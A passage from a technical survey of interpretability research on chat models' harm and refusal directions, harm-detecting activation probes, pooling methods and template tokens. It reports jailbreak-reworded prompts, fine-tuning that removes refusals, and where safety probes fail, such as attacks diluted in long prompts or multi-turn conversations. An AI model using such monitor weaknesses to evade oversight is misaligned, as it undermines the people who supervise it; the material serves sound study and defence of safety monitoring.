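The models behaved as the table describes. Adding the harmfulness direction changed answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Without steering, the answer about a harmful request, such as one to make a bomb, is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed answers about such requests to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

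The unchanged "No" for the cake is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because a direction with no effect would give the same result. The other cases are more informative. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", although nothing suggests that making a model less inclined to refuse should make a cake seem dangerous. In the bomb example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the direction turns "Certainly" into "No". Both results make sense if the direction promotes negative words over affirmative ones, whatever the question.

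Answering "No" is also different from refusing, because the model has still answered the question. The task therefore shows that the refusal direction affects the choice of words, but it doesn't rule out a deeper representation of declining. Zhao and colleagues also applied the harmfulness direction only before the question, but applied the refusal direction at every token because it had little effect otherwise. They had to word the question differently for different models, since some ignored it and responded to the original request.

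Another concern is whether steering along the harmfulness direction has any effect that a random vector of the same length would not. The refusal direction can't serve as a neutral baseline, because it also pushes answers toward "No". In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried the task on newer models. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test, where the steering vector had the same length as a random control, it flipped no replies in Llama and pushed the answers toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model alone.

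The causal evidence is therefore positive but uneven. The three original models gave similar results with several wordings of the question, which would be unlikely by chance. But the control failed on a close relative of one of those models, so a new study that uses reply inversion should include random directions of matched length.

### What a cosine of 0.1 can show

The harmfulness and refusal directions also point different ways. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 between them. For comparison, the hidden states of held-out instructions had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction when the model refused and −0.14 when it accepted. Two random directions in Llama 2's 4,096-dimensional hidden space typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap of 0.1 is small but probably larger than chance.

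Both directions come mainly from the same contrast, between refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones, but at different tokens. A low similarity between them shows that this contrast looks different at the two positions. It doesn't show that one direction represents harm and the other refusal, so the exceptions and the reply inversion task matter more for deciding whether the two are separate concepts in the model.

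The positions would differ somewhat whatever they encode. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many independent dimensions the hidden states vary along. At the template token where the model settles its reply, the estimate was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. At tokens in the text itself, it was above 33 in the three models with reported values. (The paper describes the template token both as the one before the assistant header and as the last one before the reply, which are different positions.) A direction from such a narrow space is unlikely to line up closely with one from a much wider space. Reblitz-Richardson therefore says that the architecture makes a near-right angle between the content and decision directions likely, so finding one is unsurprising.

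Results from GPT-OSS-20B show how much the choice of token matters. The harm direction at the end of the instruction had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with a refusal direction from later in the sequence. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions from the instruction token, the similarity was 0.977 after rescaling each dimension. The contrasts used to compute those two directions overlap, so a high similarity was nearly guaranteed. Still, relabelling much the same prompts isn't enough to obtain a separate refusal direction at the last user token.

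The similarity between the harm and refusal directions also changes with depth. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and compared them at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity peaked around layer 12 and fell in later layers, with the clearest separation between layers 20 and 28. In the original Llama 3, steering worked best at layers close to that peak (layer 9 for harm and layer 11 for refusal). The directions may therefore be hardest to tell apart roughly where they most influence behaviour, though the two Llama versions are different models.

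Qwen2.5-7B had no comparable peak in the middle layers. Its similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, then rose sharply at the last layer, layer 28. Chua and colleagues also compared five model families, each at a layer chosen for its clear structure, and found the cleanest separation in Llama and Gemma and more overlap in Mistral and Qwen. The overlap in Qwen seems at odds with its low similarity across most layers. Given these differences, a single average such as 0.1 for Llama 2 shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models or for a particular layer.

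Even perpendicular directions can have related effects. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, steered the last user token of harmless prompts along directions made exactly perpendicular to general harm at the steered layer. In later layers, the hidden states usually moved toward general harm, and by more than with random perpendicular directions. Later layers can turn one direction into another, so a signal that looks separate from refusal at layer 12 may still contribute to it by layer 20.

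### Which kind of harm

A state that reflects how the model represents a request should differ between a request for malware and one for hate speech, while a state that reflects only the coming refusal could be much the same for both. Zhao and colleagues checked this with CatQA, a dataset that sorts harmful questions into 11 risk categories. They extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category, then compared each direction with those of the same type from the other ten categories.

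In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Harmfulness directions varied more between categories than refusal directions did in all three models, though less in Llama 2 than in the other two.

The differences also affected behaviour. Zhao and colleagues ran requests from the hate category through the reply inversion task and subtracted the harmfulness directions of various categories. Higher numbers mean the model answered "No" more often, as if the request were harmless.

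| Direction subtracted from hate-category requests in Qwen2 | "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

A researcher who builds one general harm direction at the last user token may therefore miss much of the information there about a particular kind of harm.

Part of the variation could come from ordinary subject matter. The last user token is close to the words of the request, and hate speech differs from malware in vocabulary as well as in the kind of harm. Park and colleagues controlled for this with pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share a topic and sentence form. In one pair, both prompts ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for illegal cannabis and the other for heirloom tomatoes. For each CatQA category, they collected 100 pairs, read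 the states at the last user token, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They then removed the component along a general harm direction, as in directional ablation, which left a residual specific to the category.

Park and colleagues added these residuals to harmless requests in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and asked the models whether the requests could cause harm. The residuals for hate and for adult content increased "Certainly" answers the most in all three models, while several others had almost no effect. The ranking of the categories was nearly the same across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. Since all the residuals had the same length within a model, length can't explain the differences between categories. These results partly answer the doubt raised by the failed Llama-3.1 control, although they come from category residuals and not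 the general harm direction.

Some residuals also changed the answer about harm while causing few refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate residual raised "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of ordinary harmless requests. The illegal-activity residual raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time. This is good support for reading harm at the last user token, because the hate residual changed the answer about harm far more than it changed refusal, even though harm and refusal occurred together in every pair of prompts. Park and colleagues had kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

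The final prompt token encodes what the request is about as well as refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear readout of ten harm categories on the states at that position, using only harmful prompts. On 982 test prompts, the average AUROC across categories was 0.937, compared with 0.497 after training on shuffled labels. This is compatible with the similarity of 0.89 between refusal directions, because a difference between averages mostly shows what refused prompts have in common, while a trained readout can pick up the small differences that remain. The AUROC was already 0.903 at the first transformer block, so the readout may depend largely on topic words that attention copies over early.

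### A harm detector at the last user token

Zhao and colleagues turned the clustering score into a detector called Latent Guard. It computes s at the last user token in every layer, averages the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the average is positive. Computing the centres takes only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and the hidden states come from the pass the model already makes over the prompt. They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

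On the prompts where harm and behaviour disagree, the detector's accuracy was:

| Chat model | Detector | Harmless prompts that the chat model refused | Harmful prompts that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 84.4% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 91.6% | 54.6% |
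| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 59.4% |

Latent Guard was better in five of the six comparisons. On harmful requests reworded to get past refusal, it matched or beat Llama Guard 3 in seven of nine. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the score at the last user token classified only a little over half of the harmful prompts that the models had accepted as harmful, so its sign is much less reliable in those models than in Llama 2.

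The detector also kept working after the models' behaviour changed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, after which the models accepted harmful requests they had not seen in training. The harm scores of those requests at the last user token hardly changed. The activations at the final prompt token changed only partly along with the behaviour, so the result is limited evidence for the contrast between the positions. The difference at that token between newly accepted harmful prompts and harmless ones still worked as a refusal direction when the researchers added it to other prompts.

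Results were much worse on data from other sources. ToxicChat consists of real messages from users to a chatbot, and the accuracy there was:

| Detector | Safe messages | Unsafe messages | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.6% | 47.2% | 69.9% |
| Latent Guard, Llama 3 | 83.5% | 31.7% | 57.6% |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 | 80.1% | 34.0% | 57.1% |
| Latent Guard, Llama 2 | 35.3% | 72.7% | 54.0% |

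Guessing would give a mean of 50%, so none of the three Latent Guards did much better than chance. The Llama 2 version flagged nearly two thirds of the safe messages, while the other two missed about two thirds of the unsafe ones. The models would err in opposite directions like this if zero were the wrong threshold for new data, and wrong in a different way for each model. Setting the threshold on a few labelled messages might recover some of the loss, and AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would show how much.

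On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught 20.0% to 50.9% of the unsafe text, depending on the type, and the Llama 3 version caught 25.0% to 52.9%. The Llama 2 version caught at least 79.8% of every type. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it generalises better because Llama 2's harmfulness directions are more alike across categories. However, its results on safe ToxicChat messages suggest that it catches more unsafe text because it flags most text.

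They attribute the poor results to the difference between the test data and the examples used to compute the centres. Many of the moderation texts are not clear requests. One that the Qwen2 version rated among the least harmful is an antisemitic passage about capitalism that contains no request. The same problem could affect work on emotional tone, because angry or distressed messages often contain no request either, and a direction built from requests may not work on them.

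Adding a few examples of the right type, such as 50 sexual texts, to the harmful centre raised the Qwen2 version's scores on the moderation dataset to between 83.3% and 94.7%. The last user token evidently holds information about these kinds of harm that the original centres didn't capture. But the moderation dataset scores cover only unsafe text, so they don't measure how many harmless messages the updated centre would also flag.

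## The case for averaging over a span of tokens

A reading at the last user token or the final prompt token depends on a single hidden state. That is reasonable for refusal, which is largely settled by the first word of the response in a chat model without a reasoning step, but it suits tone less well. Suppose a user writes, "I've asked this three times and you keep ignoring me. What is France's capital?" The message ends with the same tokens as the calm version, and the irritation is expressed several tokens earlier. Attention may or may not have carried that information forward to the question mark.

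An average over the whole message includes the irritated words wherever they fall. It should also cancel some noise, because part of every hidden state reflects the current word and the likely next word, which change from token to token while the tone often persists. The average also depends little on any one token's identity. In a 40-token message, a final exclamation mark contributes only one fortieth of the average.

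The drawback is that averaging weights every token equally, including those with no bearing on tone. Causal attention makes this worse, because activations at early tokens can't reflect what the user writes later.

### Mean, maximum and learned weights

Take a span of n tokens with hidden states h₁ to hₙ at one layer, and a direction w that gives each token a score sᵢ = w · hᵢ. The two simplest ways to pool the scores are

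mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

max score = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

The mean suits a property that runs through the text, and the maximum suits one that shows up in a few words. Attention pooling learns from labelled examples how much each token should count:

attention score = Σ aᵢ (v · hᵢ), where aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σ exp(q · hⱼ)

Here v scores each token, as w did, and a second learned vector, q, sets that token's weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. This attention is part of the probe and is separate from the attention inside the language model.

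*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the two vectors interact. Its probe is meant to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. In one message, v gave the word "jammer" a high score, but q put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

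They also tried two compromises between the mean and the maximum. Softmax pooling makes each weight aᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/φ), so the result moves from near the maximum to near the mean as φ increases. The other method averages the scores in every window of T neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence.

It is easy to confuse averaging hidden states with averaging scores. For a fixed linear direction the two give the same number:

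w · (mean of the hᵢ) = mean of the (w · hᵢ)

The states the researcher uses to find w matter because w separates states of that kind, whether they are averages over a span or states at the last user token. A direction fitted at the last user token may mean little at the fifth word of the message, and averaging its scores over the message doesn't fix this.

The order does matter if there is a nonlinear step in between. Suppose a message has two tokens with scores of 6 and −2. Their mean is 2, which σ turns into a probability of 0.88. If the researcher applies σ to each score first and then averages, the result is 0.56. "Mean pooling" can therefore refer to different computations in different papers.

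### How much noise an average removes

Suppose a message has 40 tokens. Four of them project 2.0 onto a tone direction and the other 36 project 0, so the mean projection is 4 × 2.0 / 40 = 0.2. If each projection also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √40, or about 0.08. The signal in the mean is then about 2.5 times the noise.

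Now suppose that the model gathers information about the tone at one summary token, whose activation has a projection of 1.5 with the same noise of 0.5. Its signal is 3 times the noise, which is a slightly better ratio than the average gives. Averaging reduced the noise by a factor of about six, but it also reduced the signal from 2.0 at a token that carries the tone to 0.2.

In general, if m of n tokens carry a signal s and the noise per token is σₙ, the ratio for the mean is

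signal / noise = m × s / (σₙ × √n)

The table varies the example. The AUROC column assumes normally distributed noise and calm messages that project 0 on average.

| Reading | Signal | Noise | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 4 toned tokens in 40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 8 toned tokens in 40 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 5.1 | above 0.99 |
| Mean, 4 toned tokens in 400 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
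| Mean, 4 toned tokens in 40, noise correlated at 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 1.1 | 0.79 |
| One summary token | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.98 |

A fifth toned token would be enough to put the mean ahead of the summary token. Correlated noise favors the summary token, and it is probably more realistic than independent noise, since all the tokens in a message share a topic and a writer. If every pair of tokens has a noise correlation of only 0.1, the noise in the mean is more than double what it would be if the noise were independent.

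The maximum would work well here. The highest score would average about 2.5 in the angry message, against about 1.1 in a calm message of 40 tokens. But the highest score in a calm message grows with length, because more tokens mean more chances of a high score by luck. In a calm text of a million tokens, it would be about 2.4, nearly the same as in the short angry message.

### Emotion vectors from averaged stories

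The best-known tone directions come from averaged spans. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They built a vector for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", in five steps:

1. They had the model write stories of about a paragraph in which a character experiences a given emotion. There were 100 topics and 12 stories per topic and emotion, which makes 1,200 stories for each emotion and about 205,000 in all.
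2. In each story, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point they expected the emotion to be apparent.
3. They averaged these results over all the stories for one emotion.
4. They subtracted the average over all emotions.
5. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions in which those hidden states vary (enough of them to account for 50% of the variance), and removed these components from each vector.

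Starting at the 50th token addresses the causal problem by dropping the states that the model computed before the story had shown much emotion. Subtracting the average over emotions should remove most of the subject matter, because the stories for every emotion use the same 100 topics. The fifth step applies directional ablation to the vector itself, once for each neutral direction. Sofroniew and colleagues report that this step reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but that their qualitative findings also hold without it.

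Averaging over tokens matters here more for what the vector represents than for reducing noise. A story has no template token at which the model might summarize it, and its last word could be anything, whereas a span of tokens covers many ways of showing the same emotion. With 1,200 stories per emotion, averaging a single token from each story would already reduce independent noise from 0.5 to about 0.014.

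When Sofroniew and colleagues ran the vectors over the stories, the vectors generally responded most strongly where the text expressed the emotion or let a reader infer it. This suggests that tone, at least in fiction, is more concentrated than the case for averaging assumes, and closer to the example of 4 tokens in 40. If so, a plain mean is a wasteful way to score a new text, even if it is a good way to build the vector. Sofroniew and colleagues often use the vectors at single tokens, such as the colon after "Assistant", where the readings predict the emotional tone of the reply.

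### When the average loses the emotion

Averaging did much worse in a direct comparison on emotional text. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B 36,308 single-label comments from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that annotators had labeled using 27 emotions plus neutral. The prompt asked the model to identify the single emotion in the text, then gave the comment, and ended with "Emotion:" and the usual template tokens.

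They trained no probe for this comparison. Instead, they applied k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups by closeness, and checked how well the groups matched the human labels. Their measure was adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (maximum MI − expected MI)

Mutual information (MI) is how much knowing a comment's group reveals about its label. The expected value is the MI that random grouping would give. An AMI of 1 means the groups match the labels exactly, and 0 means they match no better than chance. The figures are for the best layer in each case.

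| Hidden states | AMI, 28 categories | AMI, 4 sentiment classes |
|---|---|---|
| Final prompt token | .171 | .129 |
| Mean over the comment | .045 | .010 |
| Mean over the full prompt | .042 | .003 |

The prompt gives the final position a large advantage. The model has just read "Emotion:" and is about to write an emotion word, so its state there should contain the answer. The comment's tokens also come after the instruction, so the model's states at those tokens can reflect it, but the model doesn't have to answer at any of them.

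Iyer and colleagues also ran the comments without the question. AMI fell from .171 to .106 for the 28 categories and from .129 to .056 for the four sentiment classes, so much of the agreement at the final position depends on the question. Its wording also matters, since AMI was .135 when the prompt listed all 28 labels for the model to choose from.

Even without the question, the single-token figure of .106 is more than twice the .045 for the mean over the comment. The two aren't directly comparable, because the .045 comes from the prompt with the question, and there is no averaged figure for the text alone. A fair test for someone studying ordinary conversations would compare a single token with an average on prompts that don't ask about emotion.

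The mean over the full prompt also includes the text before the comment, which is identical in every prompt and so has the same hidden states. These tokens make up a larger share of the average when the comment is short. Two equally angry comments of different lengths will therefore have different averages, and a clustering algorithm may group comments by length.

K-means can also miss information that the activations contain, whichever tokens they are read from. It groups vectors by whatever varies most, which in an average over a comment may well be the topic. The emotion could still be encoded in a direction with less variation, where a probe trained on labels would find it. At the final position in the same model, a linear classifier recovered the 28 categories with a macro F1 of 0.376 (an accuracy score that gives each category equal weight and has a maximum of 1), although the AMI of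 the k-means clusters was only 0.171. Iyer and colleagues present the pooling comparison as a choice of method for one small model and don't claim that the final position is best in general.

### Averages and last tokens with a trained direction

With labels, the gap nearly disappears for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared readings in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on two tasks: telling true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and telling positive from negative Yelp reviews, which they cut after 120 words. They used no chat template, so "last token" here means the last token of the text, the nearest equivalent of the last user token.

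They took three approaches to scoring a text:

- For the last-token reading, they estimated a direction from last-token states and scored new texts at the last token.
- For max pooling, they kept the direction from last-token states, scored every token with it and took the highest score.
- For mean pooling, they averaged the states of each text, estimated a new direction from the averages and scored the averages of new texts.

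Pooling covered only the answer for TruthfulQA and the whole excerpt for reviews. The table shows the AUROC on held-out texts and the change from the last-token reading, with 95% intervals. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

| Task | Model | Last token | Change with max pooling | Change with mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
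| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 (−0.066 to −0.036)* | −0.016 (−0.026 to −0.007)* |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 (−0.114 to −0.073)* | −0.007 (−0.015 to +0.001) |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 (−0.126 to −0.078)* | −0.013 (−0.023 to −0.005)* |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 (−0.063 to −0.025)* | +0.006 (−0.001 to +0.015) |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 (−0.106 to −0.050)* | +0.015 (+0.003 to +0.029) |
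| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 (−0.076 to −0.034)* | +0.009 (+0.001 to +0.019) |

Mean pooling was slightly better for sentiment in all three models, though none of the gains was statistically significant after the correction. The gains look small because the scores are close to the maximum. In Qwen, using the last token put about 32 of every 1,000 pairs of reviews in the wrong order, and using the mean put about 17 in the wrong order, so the gain, if real, roughly halves the errors.

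The mean was worse for truthfulness, significantly so in two models. This fits the causal argument, because nothing in "The capital of France is Lyon" is false until the last word, so an average mixes one informative state with several from before the error. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that sentiment, by contrast, is present throughout a review.

The last token did surprisingly well on reviews, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, even though cutting the text after 120 words often leaves that token in the middle of a sentence. This suggests that attention makes the overall sentiment available at most late tokens, not only at full stops or markers. Star reviews are an easy case, though, because their writers set out to praise or complain, while a user who asks for help with a spreadsheet may only sound a little curt.

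The results for max pooling are weaker evidence than they seem. Sadeghi and Becker took the direction from last-token states, so the loss of up to 0.10 mainly shows that this direction works poorly at other tokens. They also tried taking the direction from averaged states and scoring by the maximum, which never beat the last token either. They did not fit a direction to the individual tokens across the span, which would have been the natural choice for max pooling.

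### When new texts look different from the training texts

Sadeghi and Becker trained and tested on texts of the same kind. McKenzie and colleagues trained six types of probe on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using short messages written by GPT-4o, but tested them on outside data that included medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues and conversations involving software tools. In these tests, other probes outperformed the one that read the last token.

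Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them. Attention pooling had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, and softmax pooling was slightly ahead on the final test sets. The last-token probe was consistently poor. The maximum and the rolling windows did nearly as well as the top three on the doctor–patient dialogues, possibly because a few specific words determine the label there.

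McKenzie and colleagues think the three best methods did well because the stakes of a conversation often depend on every token, and only these methods take all tokens into account. This isn't quite right, because the last hidden state can also draw on the entire conversation. Another possible reason is that the test data differed from the training data. A last-token probe learns from how its training texts end, and a written message ends differently from a medical note or a tool call, while an average depends less on the ending.

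Researchers often build a tone direction from generated sentences and then apply it to real conversations. A last-token probe that scores 0.98 on held-out generated sentences may do much worse on real conversations. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the mean worked best with small sets of labelled training data, while attention and softmax pooling needed more examples to outperform it.

Learned weights don't stop a probe from reacting to single words. The attention probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Harmless text can also lower the score of a harmful part. For example, this could happen when a request for instructions on harassing people followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

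### Long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that dilution becomes extreme in long prompts. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then hid such requests among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts they used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt that long, a 100-token attack would contribute about one nine-thousandth of the mean.

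| Pooling method | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, scored by maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

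The two linear probes make a neat comparison, because the procedure for training them is the same. For the moving average, Kramár and colleagues train an ordinary mean probe and change only the scoring. They run through the text computing

eᵢ = 0.5 × sᵢ + 0.5 × eᵢ₋₁

and keep the highest value of e. The share of missed attacks in long prompts fell from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the training had produced a usable direction and the mean had buried the signal. The new cost was false alarms, as the illustration with a million calm tokens would predict. Attention pooling suffered from dilution too, since each irrelevant token still gets a small positive weight and a million small weights add up. Taking attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest gave a better balance.

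These percentages depend on the thresholds as well as the pooling method. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts and weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. With a threshold tuned to long prompts, the mean might have caught more attacks. The linear probes may also have been weaker than necessary. On separate public datasets, the team's linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.814, against 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work, and they attributed the gap to training settings meant for larger probes. They tested no last-token probe, so the results compare ways of pooling but don't show whether reading a single token would have worked.

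Training on long prompts removed most of the problem for the attention probe, which then missed 1.3% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless prompts. But training this way was 22 times as expensive. On the public datasets, where training and test texts were similar, the ordinary attention probe was among the best designs and did slightly better than the versions that took a maximum.

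People who study tone will rarely face prompts of 900,000 tokens, but averaging can also dilute the signal in a shorter conversation, such as one in which the user loses patience in the last message. Kramár and colleagues tested conversations that began harmlessly and turned into attacks over several turns. The mean missed 63.3% of them and attention pooling missed 35.9%. The maximum of the moving average missed only 5.4%, but it also flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. A researcher who wants the tone of the latest message can avoid much of this dilution by averaging over that message alone. The hidden states in that message can still draw on earlier turns through attention.

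## Do template tokens gather information about the whole turn?

An average covers every word the user wrote, but a single template token is simpler to read. It could be just as informative if the model has already collected the message's content and tone there. This raises three questions that need different evidence. A probe can show whether template tokens contain information about the message. Establishing whether the model uses that information when it prepares the reply takes an intervention such as activation patching. Deleting the template tokens tests whether the model depends on them, in which case its behaviour should change.

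A template token can contain information that the model doesn't use or doesn't need. For example, the end-of-turn marker might contain information about the user's irritation that no later computation uses. Or the model might use that information when the marker is present, but get it from the user's words when the marker is missing.

### One token, six emotions

The simplest way to show that a token holds information from elsewhere is to keep the token the same while changing the text before it. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.2-3B. They wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events, without emotion words, and asked the model to respond to each one with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn. They put the request for an emotion in the system prompt, so the six versions of each prompt had the same user message and last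 token. They recorded that token's hidden state whenever the reply expressed the requested emotion, which happened in nearly 99% of cases.

In plots of the first layer, the six states for an event lay on top of each other. They began to cluster by emotion at layer 9 of 28. By layer 12, anger was close to disgust and sadness was close to fear, while happiness and surprise were separate. This arrangement stayed stable in later layers.

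Layer 9 is probably not where the emotion first arrives, though. Wang and colleagues also removed what the six versions had in common:

emotion part = h(event, emotion) − mean of h(event, ·) over the six emotions

Vectors computed this way already separated the emotions in the first layer, where a linear probe reached the maximum F1 score of 1. So layer 9 seems to be roughly where emotion becomes one of the largest differences between the states. But the six system prompts contain different words, and a little attention to those words is enough to leave a difference that a probe can detect. A successful probe at a template token, especially in an early layer, is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred anything at that token.

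A few attention heads in each layer seem to carry most of the trace. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads with the largest effect on the emotion score, the score fell steeply for the first few in each layer and then levelled off.

Two things limit what the experiment shows about reading a user's tone. First, the emotion came from an instruction about how to reply, so the clusters may reflect the planned reply rather than anything about the user. Second, Wang and colleagues don't make it quite clear which token they read. They call it the last input token in one place and the last token of the user input in another, so it could be the final prompt token or the last user token. The reasoning about identical tokens applies to both, but only a reading from the final prompt token would be direct evidence about the template.

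### What chat training changes at template tokens

A base model has learned only to continue text, so it gives template tokens no special role in a conversation. Comparing it with the chat model built from it can show how much of the difference between the two lies at those tokens. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) makes this comparison for Gemma 2 2B, using activations from layer 13, in the middle of the network.

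Their tool, a crosscoder, describes the hidden states of both models as sums over a shared list of features, called latents:

base state ≈ Σ fⱼ × bⱼ + constant

chat state ≈ Σ fⱼ × cⱼ + constant

For a given token, fⱼ is the strength of latent j. This strength is the same for both models and is zero for most latents. The directions bⱼ and cⱼ differ between the models. If bⱼ has almost zero length but cⱼ does not, latent j helps to describe only the chat model. An older way of training crosscoders often mistakenly produced such latents for features that the base model also had, so Minder and colleagues used a different method that largely avoids this.

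Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. The chat-only latents respond to quite specific properties of a message. One reached a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?", which asks about the model itself, but only 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user or to different grounds for refusal. They don't report which of these latents belong to the 40%, so we can't conclude that template tokens register all of these properties.

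They also tested how much the template tokens matter for the output. They built a hybrid that took the chat model's states at template tokens and the base model's states everywhere else, then ran the chat model's remaining layers on it. The KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's averaged 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the second to tenth reply tokens. They left out the first reply token because the model predicts it from a template token, where the hybrid has the chat model's own state.

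Early in the reply, this reduced the divergence about as much as adding the most chat-specific latents to the base states at every token, which cut it by half. So roughly half of what chat training changes in the first 13 layers, measured by its effect on the start of the reply, seems to be at template tokens, although they are a small minority of all tokens. Minder and colleagues stress that a considerable difference remains.

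The hybrid still had the base model's states for the user's words, and the later layers could read the message from them. The experiment therefore locates what chat training added, but it doesn't show that the model has moved the message itself into the template.

### Attention moves from the message to the template

A study of refusal gives better evidence that the model uses the information it collects at template tokens. Leong and colleagues asked where the final prompt token gets the information that leads to a refusal. They studied six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma 2, two models from the Llama 3 family, Llama 2 and Mistral. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench and the harmless ones from a cleaned version of the Alpaca instruction dataset. They paired harmful and harmless requests of the same length, so every template token had the same position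 in both prompts.

They began with attention weights. For each attention head, they added up the weights from the final prompt token to all the tokens in a region, averaged over prompts, and compared the two classes:

shift(region) = attention to region, harmful prompts − attention to region, harmless prompts

A hypothetical head that gives the template region 30% of its attention on harmless prompts and 55% on harmful ones would have a shift of 0.25. Across the six models, the template region had more heads with large positive shifts than with large negative ones, and the message had the opposite pattern. In one head in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B, the final newline attended to the noun "tea" when the request was harmless and to the role word "assistant" when it was harmful.

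The averages are less dramatic, and they show that Llama 2 works differently.

| Model | Text before the message | Message | Template region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +0.005 | −0.050 | +0.045 |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.153 | −0.178 | +0.025 |

The changes in each row add up to zero because a head's attention weights always sum to 1. In Llama 3, nearly all the attention that the message lost went to the template. In Llama 2, most of it went to the first token of the prompt. Leong and colleagues connect this with attention sinks, a known pattern in transformers where a head puts its weight on the first token when it has nothing useful to read. A drop in a head's attention to the message therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the head is getting the information from other tokens.

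### Swapping what the final token reads

Attention weights show where a head looks but not what it picks up there. That is in the value vectors, which each head computes from the hidden states of the tokens it attends to. For the final prompt token, the output of a head is, leaving out the text before the message and the final token itself,

Σ aᵢvᵢ over the message + Σ aᵢvᵢ over the template region

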